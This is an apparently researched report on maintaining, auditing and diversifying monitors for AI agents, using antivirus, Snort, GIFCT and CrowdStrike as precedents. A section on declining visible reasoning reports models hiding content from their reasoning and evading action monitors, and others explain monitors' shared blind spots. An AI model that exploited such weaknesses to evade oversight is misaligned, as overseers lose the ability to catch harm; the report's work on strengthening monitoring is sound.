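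The vendors had a better case against the magazine's test of anti-spyware products. The test used Spycar, a program that imitates the behaviour of spyware. Virus Bulletin's *More ConsumerReports complaints* (2006) explains that Spycar was meant for detectors that watch how a program behaves, but the magazine used it to test scans that a user starts by hand. The test apparently included no real spyware. A product could therefore fail it and still protect people well. Testing a guard model designed for single messages on attacks spread over a whole session would be a similar mistake, unless the deployer was relying on it to catch such attacks.

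These quarrels helped bring testers and vendors together. Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008) reports that they set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) after a 2007 workshop in Iceland to write guidelines for tests. One founding vendor, ALWIL Software, said in AMTSO's *Member Companies Comment on Taking First Steps Towards Forming Anti-Malware Testing Standards* (2008) that test results were often questionable even when the tester had ample money and skill.

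A vendor has an obvious motive to say this about tests it might fail, and a standards body that includes vendors can steer testers away from embarrassing questions. *Daze of Whine and Neuroses*, from ESET, another antivirus company, asks whether vendors and testers have close enough aims to keep working together. But the Spycar episode shows that testers make mistakes and that vendors may be the first to spot them.

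*The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) distinguishes an outside tester's independence from its competence. The paper considers Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, mostly independent even though it shares origins with the vendor Sophos. Critics of the laboratory that *Consumer Reports* hired attacked its methods but not its honesty. Anyone choosing an auditor for an agent monitor has to ask about both independence and competence, as well as who pays the auditor.

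### Fingerprints that outsiders couldn't inspect

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by technology companies, runs a shared database that outsiders can't inspect. When a member finds a terrorist video, its software computes a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the video, and adds it to the database. Other members compare new uploads with the database and decide for themselves what to do about a match. Nobody can turn a hash back into the video, so even a person with the full database couldn't tell whether an entry was propaganda or a news report.

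In 2020 Just Security's *GIFCT* complained that regulators and researchers could not review any of the material behind the entries in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's database. The forum's member companies replied that European privacy law prevented them from keeping that material. About 72% of the entries were labeled "glorification of terrorist acts", one of the vaguest categories. Statewatch's *The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* warned that the database might be blocking satire, journalism and evidence of human rights abuses. Neither critic could show how often this happened, because they lacked the access they were asking for.

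GIFCT commissioned a *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Nearly everyone BSR consulted agreed that GIFCT's hash database needed outside review, but they disagreed on how to do it. Each company could keep its own material for reviewers, or GIFCT could hold it centrally, but hosting terrorist content is illegal in many countries and a central store would attract thieves. BSR thought the most practical first step was to compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist material.

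GIFCT published the assessment in full. In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), GIFCT's executive director promised better metrics and more oversight within a year. He listed outside review and researcher access among the longer-term considerations.

By the end of 2022, GIFCT had taken over management of the database from Meta and withdrawn access from five companies that weren't members. It also published more detailed statistics and carried out its first review of a sample of hashes (GIFCT, 2022). In 2025 it said it would adopt recommendations on transparency and accuracy from START, an American research consortium on terrorism (GIFCT, 2025).

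Outsiders can now read the criteria for adding an entry to GIFCT's hash database and see which companies use it, but they still can't examine the entries. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database holds about 2.4 million hashes, and only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can access it. Members can comment on each other's entries, but only about 2% of hashes have any feedback. Most of that feedback agrees with the entry, but it is little evidence about the 98% without any.

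BSR later judged that the explanations and reports had helped GIFCT win its critics' trust, but trust can rise without anyone learning the error rate. A company that published its monitor's rules and weekly alert totals might also reassure people without showing how often the monitor was wrong. BSR also found that outsiders mostly wanted to know what companies did with a match, including whether a person looked at it first. They could not have learned this from the entries, even with access to every one.

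### Private logs and confidential audits

Companies have a serious reason to keep auditors away from their monitors' records, because agents' logs contain private data and passwords that each additional reader could leak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a company's tests may be infeasible if the methods would reveal sensitive information or depend on infrastructure that the company can't share securely.

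Other industries handle the same problem with confidential audits. Before a merger, for example, a small team that takes no part in commercial decisions may examine the other company's secrets in an isolated "clean room". Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI companies. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on computers it supplies and monitors, under contracts with penalties for leaks. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it.

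Software may eventually let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For now, a confidential audit depends mostly on contracts and locked rooms, and the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

Some checks also avoid the privacy objection. GovAI's four figures are percentages and times, which contain no personal data. Synthetic attacks contain none either, so an auditor can plant one and follow it from the log to the reviewer's decision without opening a real session. This tests the running system's detector, filters and reviewers, provided the reviewers can't tell which cases the auditor planted.

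To check whether reviewers dismissed a real warning, an auditor can't rely on planted cases and has to read real alerts, along with a random sample of the flags that the filters discarded. Anthropic reports about 50 human reviews a week, so a small team in a clean room could read all the alerts reviewed in a month.

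## Maintenance: how monitors lose accuracy and who pays to keep them current

An audit describes a monitor as it was on the day of the audit. Afterwards, developers release new models, attackers try new methods and deployers connect their agents to new systems. Maintenance decay is the loss of performance that occurs when the monitor isn't updated to keep up with these changes. A faulty update also reduces performance, but does so by breaking something that worked.

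| What changes | Example | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | The new model writes less of its reasoning down | The developer |
| The agent's tools or log | The agent gets an email tool that the monitor's hooks don't record | Whoever adds the tool, often the deployer |
| Attacks | Someone finds a new way to hide instructions in a web page | The attacker, then the first victim |
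| The monitor's own model | The company behind it withdraws it | That company |
| The monitor's rules | An update removes a rule that worked | The maintainer, if it tests the update |

No supplier is the first to learn of all these changes. Anthropic knows about a new Claude model long before an independent vendor does, but it may not know that a bank has just given its AI agents access to its payments system.

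Problems with the log are easy to underrate because the detector still works. For example, a better detector would not have helped OpenAI with the condensed sessions its monitor skipped.

### How 90% becomes 49%

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions when a deployer installs it, and each month it loses 5% of whatever rate it has left. After n months it detects

0.90 × 0.95ⁿ

| Illustration: months without maintenance | Detection rate |
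|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 12 | 49% |

If 1,000 harmful sessions are spread evenly over the year, the unmaintained monitor catches about 670 of them. A maintainer who restores the rate to 90% every three months would raise that to about 830. The 5% figure is invented, and real losses probably come in jumps, such as when a developer switches the agent to a new model.

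The deployer may not notice any of this. In the earlier example of 10 million trajectories, nearly all the alerts were false, so if the detection rate halved, total alerts would fall by less than 0.05%. To see the detection rate fall, someone would have to plant the same kinds of harmful cases every few months and count how many the monitor flags.

A monitor built from a general model and a prompt can become more accurate over time if its owner swaps in a stronger model. But the agents are improving too, so the stronger monitor may only keep pace with them.

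### Antivirus updates that lost old detections

Antivirus companies update their products constantly, and some updates make them worse. *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues, 2014) measured how often this happened. The researchers set up decoy services on 1,136 internet addresses and collected 2,185 malicious files from attackers between November 2012 and March 2013. Over those 135 days, they repeatedly sent the files to VirusTotal, an online service that at the time checked each file with 46 antivirus engines.

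An engine regressed when it detected a file on one day and missed it on the next. Forty of the 46 engines did so at least once. Half of the engines regressed on 15 files or fewer, under 1% of the collection, but five regressed on more than 500 files each. The worst, MicroWorld's eScan, regressed on 2,023 files and lost each one about ten times on average, so it must have kept regaining and losing the same detections.

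A good overall score didn't rule out regressions. HouseCall, from the antivirus company Trend Micro, missed 0.4% of its daily tests, which put it among the ten best engines. It still regressed on 537 files. A buyer who compared products by their average detection rates would not have seen these regressions.

Gashi and colleagues suggest some ordinary causes for regressions, such as a vendor deleting a signature because it raises false alarms, or replacing many specific signatures with a few general ones to speed up scanning. For three engines, regressions were strongly correlated with changes in the names the engine gave malware. That would fit a vendor editing its rules without retesting them, but the researchers couldn't see how any vendor worked.

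The study covers only the engines that match signatures, so another part of the full product might have caught a file that the engine stopped detecting. Some of the flickering may also have come from VirusTotal, because the researchers couldn't check how it works internally. They tested no harmless files, so they can't say how many false alarms the vendors avoided by deleting signatures.

The standard remedy in software engineering is regression testing, in which the maintainer keeps the cases the monitor has already caught and reruns them before releasing each update. With a language-model monitor, the maintainer should run each case several times, because the verdict can change from run to run. Customers can do the same if they control when updates arrive. If a vendor hosts the monitor, customers may be able to test the new version only after it has replaced the old one.

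### Four years of rule updates

Regressions can also last much longer than a day. In *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity in signature-based open-source network intrusion detection systems*, Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023) tested two open-source engines, Snort with its subscriber rules and Suricata with the Emerging Threats rules. They ran about 70 sets of rules from 2017 to 2020 on two recordings of network traffic, from July 2017 and February 2018. The recordings contained simulated attacks, and labels showed which connections were malicious.

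Updating a system's rules can reduce how many of these old attacks it catches. Suricata's detection rate rose every year, though never by more than 0.7% on the 2017 recording. On the same recording, Snort's rate fell by more than 5% with the 2018 rules, fell slightly with the 2019 rules and then rose by more than 19% with the 2020 rules. The changes were smaller on the 2018 recording.

Five rules caused most of Snort's changes on each recording. Some had been revised, and one depended on a constantly changing list of suspicious internet addresses. Another, new in 2020, raised thousands of alerts about connections whose normal opening exchange Snort hadn't detected.

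Snort's improvement in 2020 came with more false alarms. The share of harmless connections it correctly left alone fell by 1.6%. The 2017 recording has 456,752 harmless connections and 2,216 malicious ones, so the new rules produced roughly 7,000 extra false alarms and a few hundred extra detections. The rulesets also grew, and Snort took longer to process the same traffic.

Asad and colleagues used default settings and only two recordings, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Their test also measures only how well new rules catch old attacks, while customers mostly pay for updates in order to catch new ones. A supplier may sensibly drop a rule for an attack that nobody uses any more. Still, a deployer can't assume the latest ruleset catches everything the previous one did.

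### The people who write the rules

Maintainers may not notice when a monitor stops catching some attacks, because they seldom hear about the attacks it misses. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage intrusion-detection rules at nine organisations, including security firms, government bodies and a shipping company. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many of those were false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

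A rule that has stopped working raises no alerts, so it scores very well on both popular measures. One firm tests new rules on traffic from some of its biggest customers and deploys those that raise no alerts. This prevents floods of false alarms, but a rule that could never detect anything would also pass.

Most of the organisations used rules from outside suppliers, paid or free. Users complained that these rules were noisy but valued their broad coverage, which a small team could not produce alone. One analyst had found addresses in a paid ruleset that were three or four years out of date. Customers could edit a bought rule, but the supplier's next update would undo the edit, so they switched bad rules off instead.

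Suppliers' updates could also do sudden damage. One supplier added a rule that treated any use of an old file-sharing protocol as an attack, though many companies still used the protocol legitimately. When a security firm loaded the rule into its live system, it "broke everything", one employee said. Colleagues explained that a flood of alerts can bring down the database behind them, which leaves every client unwatched.

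Retiring rules takes work too. Organisations with small rulesets written for one network usually deleted a rule once the software it protected was gone. Those with thousands of rules tended to keep old ones, because someone would have to check each by hand and a wrong deletion might let a serious attack through.

Interviewees mentioned better documentation, such as a history of colleagues' changes to a rule, more often than any other improvement (in 6 of the 17 interviews). Much of the knowledge about when to trust a rule was in experienced analysts' heads. A company with an in-house monitor could lose that knowledge when one person leaves.

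Seven of the 17 interviewees worked for the same firm, so the results heavily reflect that firm's practices. The interviewees were generally satisfied with their work, and none complained that written rules adapt too slowly to new threats. Their satisfaction is only mildly reassuring, because people who rarely learn of missed attacks have little reason to be dissatisfied.

Agent monitors create the same imbalance. If a monitor wrongly blocks an engineer's command, the engineer will complain within minutes, but the maintainer may never learn of a harmful command that gets through. A maintainer who responds only to complaints will make the monitor block fewer commands with each update.

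### How Snort pays for upkeep

Even when software is free, someone has to pay for new rules. Cisco, which owns Snort, gives the engine away and charges for prompt access to the rules that its research group Talos writes. Subscribers get new rules immediately, registered users get them free after 30 days, and everyone else gets a smaller community ruleset (Chapman, 2022, *Difference community/subscription rules*).

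Subscribers therefore pay for the work, and registered users benefit from it 30 days later. This partly solves a common problem in open-source projects, where everyone wants the maintenance but nobody has to pay for it. The terms can change, though, and Snort has since adjusted its licence so that rules from one new source go only to subscribers, even after 30 days.

Support for old versions also ends. On 20 January 2026, Snort (2026) stopped publishing Talos rules for eight old versions of Snort 2 and eight of Snort 3. It told users who wanted to stay on Snort 2 to move to version 2.9.20, which it would support for longest. Nine months later, on 21 October, it ended software updates and rules for every open-source version of Snort 2, including 2.9.20, and urged users to move to Snort 3.

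Users can convert their old rules with a free tool, and the Snort 2 code is still available. A company could keep running Snort 2 and write its own rules, but it would have to take over the maintenance that Talos used to do. Few companies that chose a free ruleset are likely to have the staff for that.

Some people also rely on free rules for more than they were meant to do. Snort offered a sample list of suspicious addresses for testing whether an installation worked. By 2024 a growing number of users were relying on it as their main blocklist, and Snort began requiring them to accept terms that explain the list's purpose. Someone who downloads an open guard model's example rules could make the same mistake.

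### What a 30-day delay would cost with agents

An open-source agent monitor could be funded the way Snort is, by charging subscribers for current rules and giving everyone else older ones for free. How much accuracy free users lost would depend on what had changed since their rules were written.

Suppose attackers discover a new way to hijack agents and try it on a deployer's agents twice a day, or 60 times in 30 days. A subscriber whose updated rules stop 90% of attempts would let 6 through, while a free user whose old rules stop 30% would let 42 through. The 36 extra failures might be tolerable if each exposed a test file, but not if each led an agent to make a payment.

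A delay in updating the monitor is easier to manage after a model release than after a new attack, because the deployer can postpone adopting the model. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major models at about 110 days, so a deployer that adopted each one immediately and waited 30 days for new rules would spend about 27% of its time with an outdated monitor. It could avoid this by keeping the old agent for another month, if the developer still offers it.

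Deployers can also shorten the delay themselves. Writing a network rule takes a specialist, but an administrator can add a plain-English instruction to a language-model monitor on the day the news breaks. This helps a company that has someone following the news, but the companies most likely to choose free rules often have no one doing that.

### Why maintainers stop

Much of the maintenance cost is the same whether a monitor has one user or a thousand. If keeping a detector current takes two engineers at $200,000 a year each, a deployer working alone pays $400,000, while a vendor with 200 customers needs $2,000 from each. These numbers are hypothetical and leave out local work, such as updating the list of trusted servers, but they suggest why a small deployer would rather depend on a supplier. The deployer then has to consider whether that supplier will keep maintaining the monitor.

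| Monitor | Who pays for upkeep | Why it may stop | What the user has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The deployer | Staff leave or move to other work | The whole system, but perhaps nobody who understands it |
| Vendor-supplied | Customers | Another company buys the vendor, or it closes | Whatever the contract allows |
| Open-source | A sponsor, volunteers or subscribers | The money or interest runs out | The last published version |
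| Free hosted service | Its owner | The owner's priorities change | Nothing, once the owner switches it off |

When the engineer who maintains an in-house monitor moves to another team, nobody sends a notice, whereas a vendor that closes usually tells its customers. The monitor keeps running and raising alerts, so managers may assume that someone still maintains it.

Perspective is the clearest example of a free hosted service ending. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released it in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity (rude or abusive language that drives people out of a discussion). By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to help evaluate their models' output.

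Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has evolved and the company wants to work on new challenges. It isn't offering users direct help with moving to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields, and describes how heavily researchers had come to depend on this one proprietary tool. Because its weights aren't open, researchers can't keep a private copy running. Those who use a different tool in later studies will have trouble telling whether a model has become less toxic or the new tool gives the same text lower scores.

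Website owners can replace Perspective more easily, because general language models can now judge comments too. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion about a forum plugin built on Perspective, people recommend a feature that uses such models. One forum owner had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community, and another participant suggested a newer version. The replacement may well be better than Perspective, but each forum has to test it on its own members' posts and choose new thresholds.

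WhyLabs, a Seattle start-up, says on its website that it is "discontinuing operations". GeekWire describes it as helping companies observe their AI applications to prevent security risks and improve performance, and reports that Apple acquired the company and that its founders now work there. On 23 January 2025, WhyLabs released its platform as open source, under a licence that lets anyone run and change it. Existing customers could use the hosted service until 9 March, 45 days later.

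A customer with capable engineers could therefore keep the same monitor, but it would have about six weeks to set up servers, move its data and take over repairs while its agents or other AI applications kept running. A customer that had bought a hosted service because it lacked such engineers would gain little from the code.

An acquisition doesn't have to end an open project. The creators of Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine for applying written rules to software systems, also joined Apple, along with many colleagues from their company, Styra. They say Apple will invest more in the project, which Apple uses to control access to its cloud services. They had good reason to sound optimistic, but Open Policy Agent already had many outside users and contributors, so it depended less on one employer than WhyLabs' product did. For a deployer choosing an open monitor, the number of organisations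 that contribute repairs is probably a better sign of whether it will be maintained than its licence is.

### The decline of visible reasoning

Monitors lose some accuracy because of changes that their maintainers can't repair. The main one in late 2026 is that agents' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK's AI Security Institute that drew on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode. By December the institute had test results, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report, Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

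凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. Monitors that read only actions also caught less misbehaviour by recent models in simulated tests. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in their newest models.

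The trend is especially awkward for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that its models are safe enough to train and use. The trend seems to come partly from better pretraining, which no AI company is likely to give up.

Developers have the most ways to respond. They can avoid training methods that make reasoning less informative, though their agents may then perform worse than those of competitors willing to use such methods. They can also add probes. Anyone who runs an open-weight agent can do the same, but an outsider can change the agent's reasoning only by retraining it.

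An independent vendor that watches closed models can do neither, and it often had little access to their reasoning in the first place. *Beyond Training*, a study of what AI companies let outsiders see and control, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. The study adds that summaries lose part of the original.

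Vendors in this position have less to lose from the decline, because they already rely mainly on actions. They can improve their checks on actions, for example by looking up where data is going before they allow an agent to send it. But if agents also become better at making harmful actions look ordinary, a vendor that sees only actions will have no other evidence to use.

Vendors could at least learn sooner when their monitors need attention. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that reasoning-based monitoring depends on, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators worsen together, the earliest failed condition shows where the problem began. If developers published these indicators for each new model, a vendor could retest its monitor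 before customers switched their agents to that model. However, the developer would have to publish them on release day, when it is least willing to disclose that its new model is harder to monitor.

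## Monoculture: what happens when everyone uses the same detector

All of a vendor's customers benefit when it repairs its monitor, but they also share the monitor's blind spots. In a monoculture, many organisations depend on the same detector or on detectors with the same weaknesses. Correlated failure occurs when several monitors fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

Agent monitoring could become a monoculture even if many companies sell monitors. Many customers keep the monitor that comes with their agent, and others download one of a few popular open guard models. Different products can also run on similar models, as auto mode and Watcher do by default.

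### One attack on a hundred firms

Suppose an attack reaches 100 firms, and each firm's monitor has a 10% chance of missing it. The firms might have separate monitors that fail independently, or they might all use the same one.

| | Separate monitors | One shared monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms that miss the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no firm misses it | about 0.003% | 90% |
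| Chance that 20 or more miss it | about 0.2% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 miss it | practically zero | 10% |

Each firm has a 10% risk whether or not it shares a detector with the others, so a firm that considers only its own losses has no reason to avoid the popular one. An insurer that covers all 100 firms does. If it pays $1 million per victim, it expects to pay $10 million in both cases, but with a shared detector it must be ready to pay $100 million at once.

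The average loss stays the same only if one firm's loss doesn't depend on how many others are hit at the same time. Suppose there are enough specialists to help 20 firms promptly. Those firms lose $1 million each, and every further victim loses $5 million. With separate monitors, the expected total loss is still about $10 million. With the shared monitor, there is a 10% chance of losing $420 million, so the expected total loss is $42 million.

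The calculation also assumes that attackers choose their attacks without regard to the detector. If they can first test their attacks against a widely used detector, sharing that detector may raise the average loss as well.

### The argument about Windows

Security specialists argued against monoculture long before anyone monitored AI agents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, was likely to reach another computer running the same system.

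Redundancy means having spares, and it works well against random faults such as a broken disk. It does little against a worm, because the spares have the same flaw. To limit a worm's reach, an organisation has to diversify by using more than one kind of system, as a farmer plants more than one crop. A bank that runs two copies of one guard model can keep working if a server fails, but the second copy will probably misjudge the same attacks as the first.

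The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The association said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes a critic, Gartenberg, who argued that any popular system attracts attackers, so the alternatives would become targets too if more people used them. That is probably true, but if four systems each had a quarter of the market, an attacker would still need a flaw in each one to reach everyone.

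One malicious web page can reach agents at many companies on the same day. If those companies share a monitor that misses it, the result is much like a worm outbreak, even though the blind spot doesn't spread from machine to machine.

### CrowdStrike's update

A shared detector can also fail without any attack. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for intruders. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike sent an update to its Windows software on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the update crashed computers running the software.

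CrowdStrike had a program that checked such updates before release, but a bug in the checker let a faulty one through. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it had tested this type of update in March, had released others like it without trouble, and trusted the checker.

The CrowdStrike crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). It still grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and left people without access to banking or healthcare services. A Microsoft vice-president quoted by Mobile World Live attributed the broad impact to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. A detector's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it could do. A monitor on 1% of the world's agents could matter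 a great deal if that 1% included most of the agents that move money between banks.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again ten days later. The company's remedies, listed in Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, include releasing updates in stages and letting customers control when they arrive. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first stage that reached only 1% of those 8.5 million devices, about 85,000 would have crashed. But staging leaves most customers waiting, which could be dangerous when the update protects against an attack that is already spreading.

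A bad update to an agent monitor could stop work at every customer whose agents need the monitor's approval to act. If customers instead let agents continue when the monitor doesn't respond, all of those agents would run unmonitored. A hospital might reasonably choose one setting for an agent that orders supplies and the other for an agent that changes prescriptions.

### Two monitors that miss the same cases

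A firm can reduce its dependence on one detector by running two. How much it gains depends on how often they miss the same cases. If each monitor has a miss rate of p, and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss a harmful case with probability

p² + r·p(1−p)

The first term, p², is the rate at which two independent monitors would both miss. The second term follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, each monitor's score has variance p(1−p). Multiplying this variance by the correlation r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds p².

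If each monitor misses 10% of attacks (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. A deployer that assumed the misses were independent would expect 1%. The second monitor still catches almost half of the attacks the first one misses.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
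| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between monitors' misses matters more when the monitors are good. At r = 0.1, two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will both miss the same case about twice as often as independent ones would, while two that each miss 1% will do so about eleven times as often.

A deployer can estimate r by giving both monitors the same planted cases. If each misses 100 of 1,000 cases, and 55 of those misses are shared, r is 0.5. The deployer can't estimate r from the two makers' published detection rates, even if both are accurate, because each maker tests its monitor alone.

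### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Since many monitors are language models, their independence depends partly on whether different models make different mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this with exam questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. Raw agreement is misleading here. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they look alike on at least 82% without having anything in common. The measure is

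κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had higher scores, meaning their mistakes were more similar.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a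 Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

A judge can produce this pattern even if it has no preference for related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Similarly, a monitor could approve an agent's deletion of shared branches because it misread the user's request in the same way the agent did.

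Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. On the four-option set, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A deployer that picks the two best models on the market as its monitors may therefore get two that are unusually alike in their errors.

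These percentages aren't values of r. A monitor that either flags a case or doesn't can be wrong about a harmful case in only one way, so two monitors that are both wrong about it always agree. A deployer needs to know how often both are wrong at once, and shared exam answers are only indirect evidence of that.

False alarms can be correlated too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good judges would also have agreed to reject them. But the monitors at every firm could also flag a small software company's harmless tool, leaving the company with no customers to whom it could show that the tool was safe.

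Models from different providers can still fail in the same ways, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to how varied models are than who made them. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each. For each pair of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing the two models' answers together, which lets it reuse patterns that appear in both. They corrected for similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

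Pairs with fewer shared patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on each of ten separate benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Their chance-corrected score for shared mistakes was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

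A deployer could run this test on closed models, because it needs only their output. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable, or whether the result holds for agents with tools.

### The objection about baselines

All these findings compare the observed agreement with the agreement researchers would expect from independent models, and researchers have to choose that baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice can create or remove most of the effect. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim's study, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

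The main problem is that some attacks are harder to detect than others. Imagine two monitors that catch every easy attack and each independently miss half of the hard ones. If 20% of attacks are hard, each monitor misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same 5%. The formula gives a correlation of 0.44 between their misses, even though the monitors share nothing except that the same attacks are hard for both.

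Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of data used in the two 2025 studies, with a baseline that accounted for each question's difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues complicates this. Nobody knows a question's true difficulty, so they had to infer it from how many models got the question wrong. If all the models in the sample share a blind spot, the question just looks hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models didn't appear correlated. The correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore harder to measure the more blind spots the models share. Tieman and Markou's result is partly open to the same doubt, because their baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but uses each model's overall error rate, so shared difficulty could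 explain some of what they counted.

The objection affects which remedy a deployer needs more than how much risk it faces. In the example with hard attacks, 5% of attacks get past both monitors regardless of the cause. If the two models learned the same bad habit, a model from another company might help. If the attacks are hard for anyone to detect from that log, the deployer needs better information, such as a record of who owns the server that the agent is trying to send data to. Zanolini (2026) likewise found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors reading the same evidence can fail together, no matter who made them.

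### Antivirus engines in combination

Antivirus research has better evidence on combining detectors, because it tested real products on real malware. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian describe a system at the University of Michigan that sent each new program on a computer to ten antivirus engines. They tested the engines on 7,220 malicious files collected over the year up to November 2007. A single engine caught 83% of the files on average, and at least one of the ten caught 98%.

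The gain was larger for new malware. On files from the most recent week, one engine detected 60% on average, two detected 78%, three detected 85% and ten detected 94%. Most of the improvement came from the second and third engines.

The ten engines still had many of the same blind spots. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, about one in 18,000 of that week's files would have escaped all ten. Instead, about one in 18 (5.6%) did. Some of those files were presumably too new for any vendor to have seen, which is again the problem of shared difficulty.

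Two later studies used 1,599 malicious files from 2008 and 32 engines on VirusTotal, which rechecked the files daily for about a month. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) examined all 496 possible pairs of engines. No single engine caught every file every day, but 91 pairs did, and 163 pairs beat the best single engine.

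In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) excluded the six worst antivirus engines, since almost any partner would improve those, and tested the rest in pairs and larger groups. Almost 25% of pairs, just over half of triplets and every possible group of 15 caught everything.

These results are less impressive than they sound. The best single engine failed only about 13 of some 48,000 daily checks, so adding other engines could improve detection only slightly. Many of the files were also variants of one another. About two-thirds appeared only once, probably because the malware rewrote itself each time it spread, and these belonged to just 81 families. Both studies tested only the engines' signature matching, and neither included harmless files.

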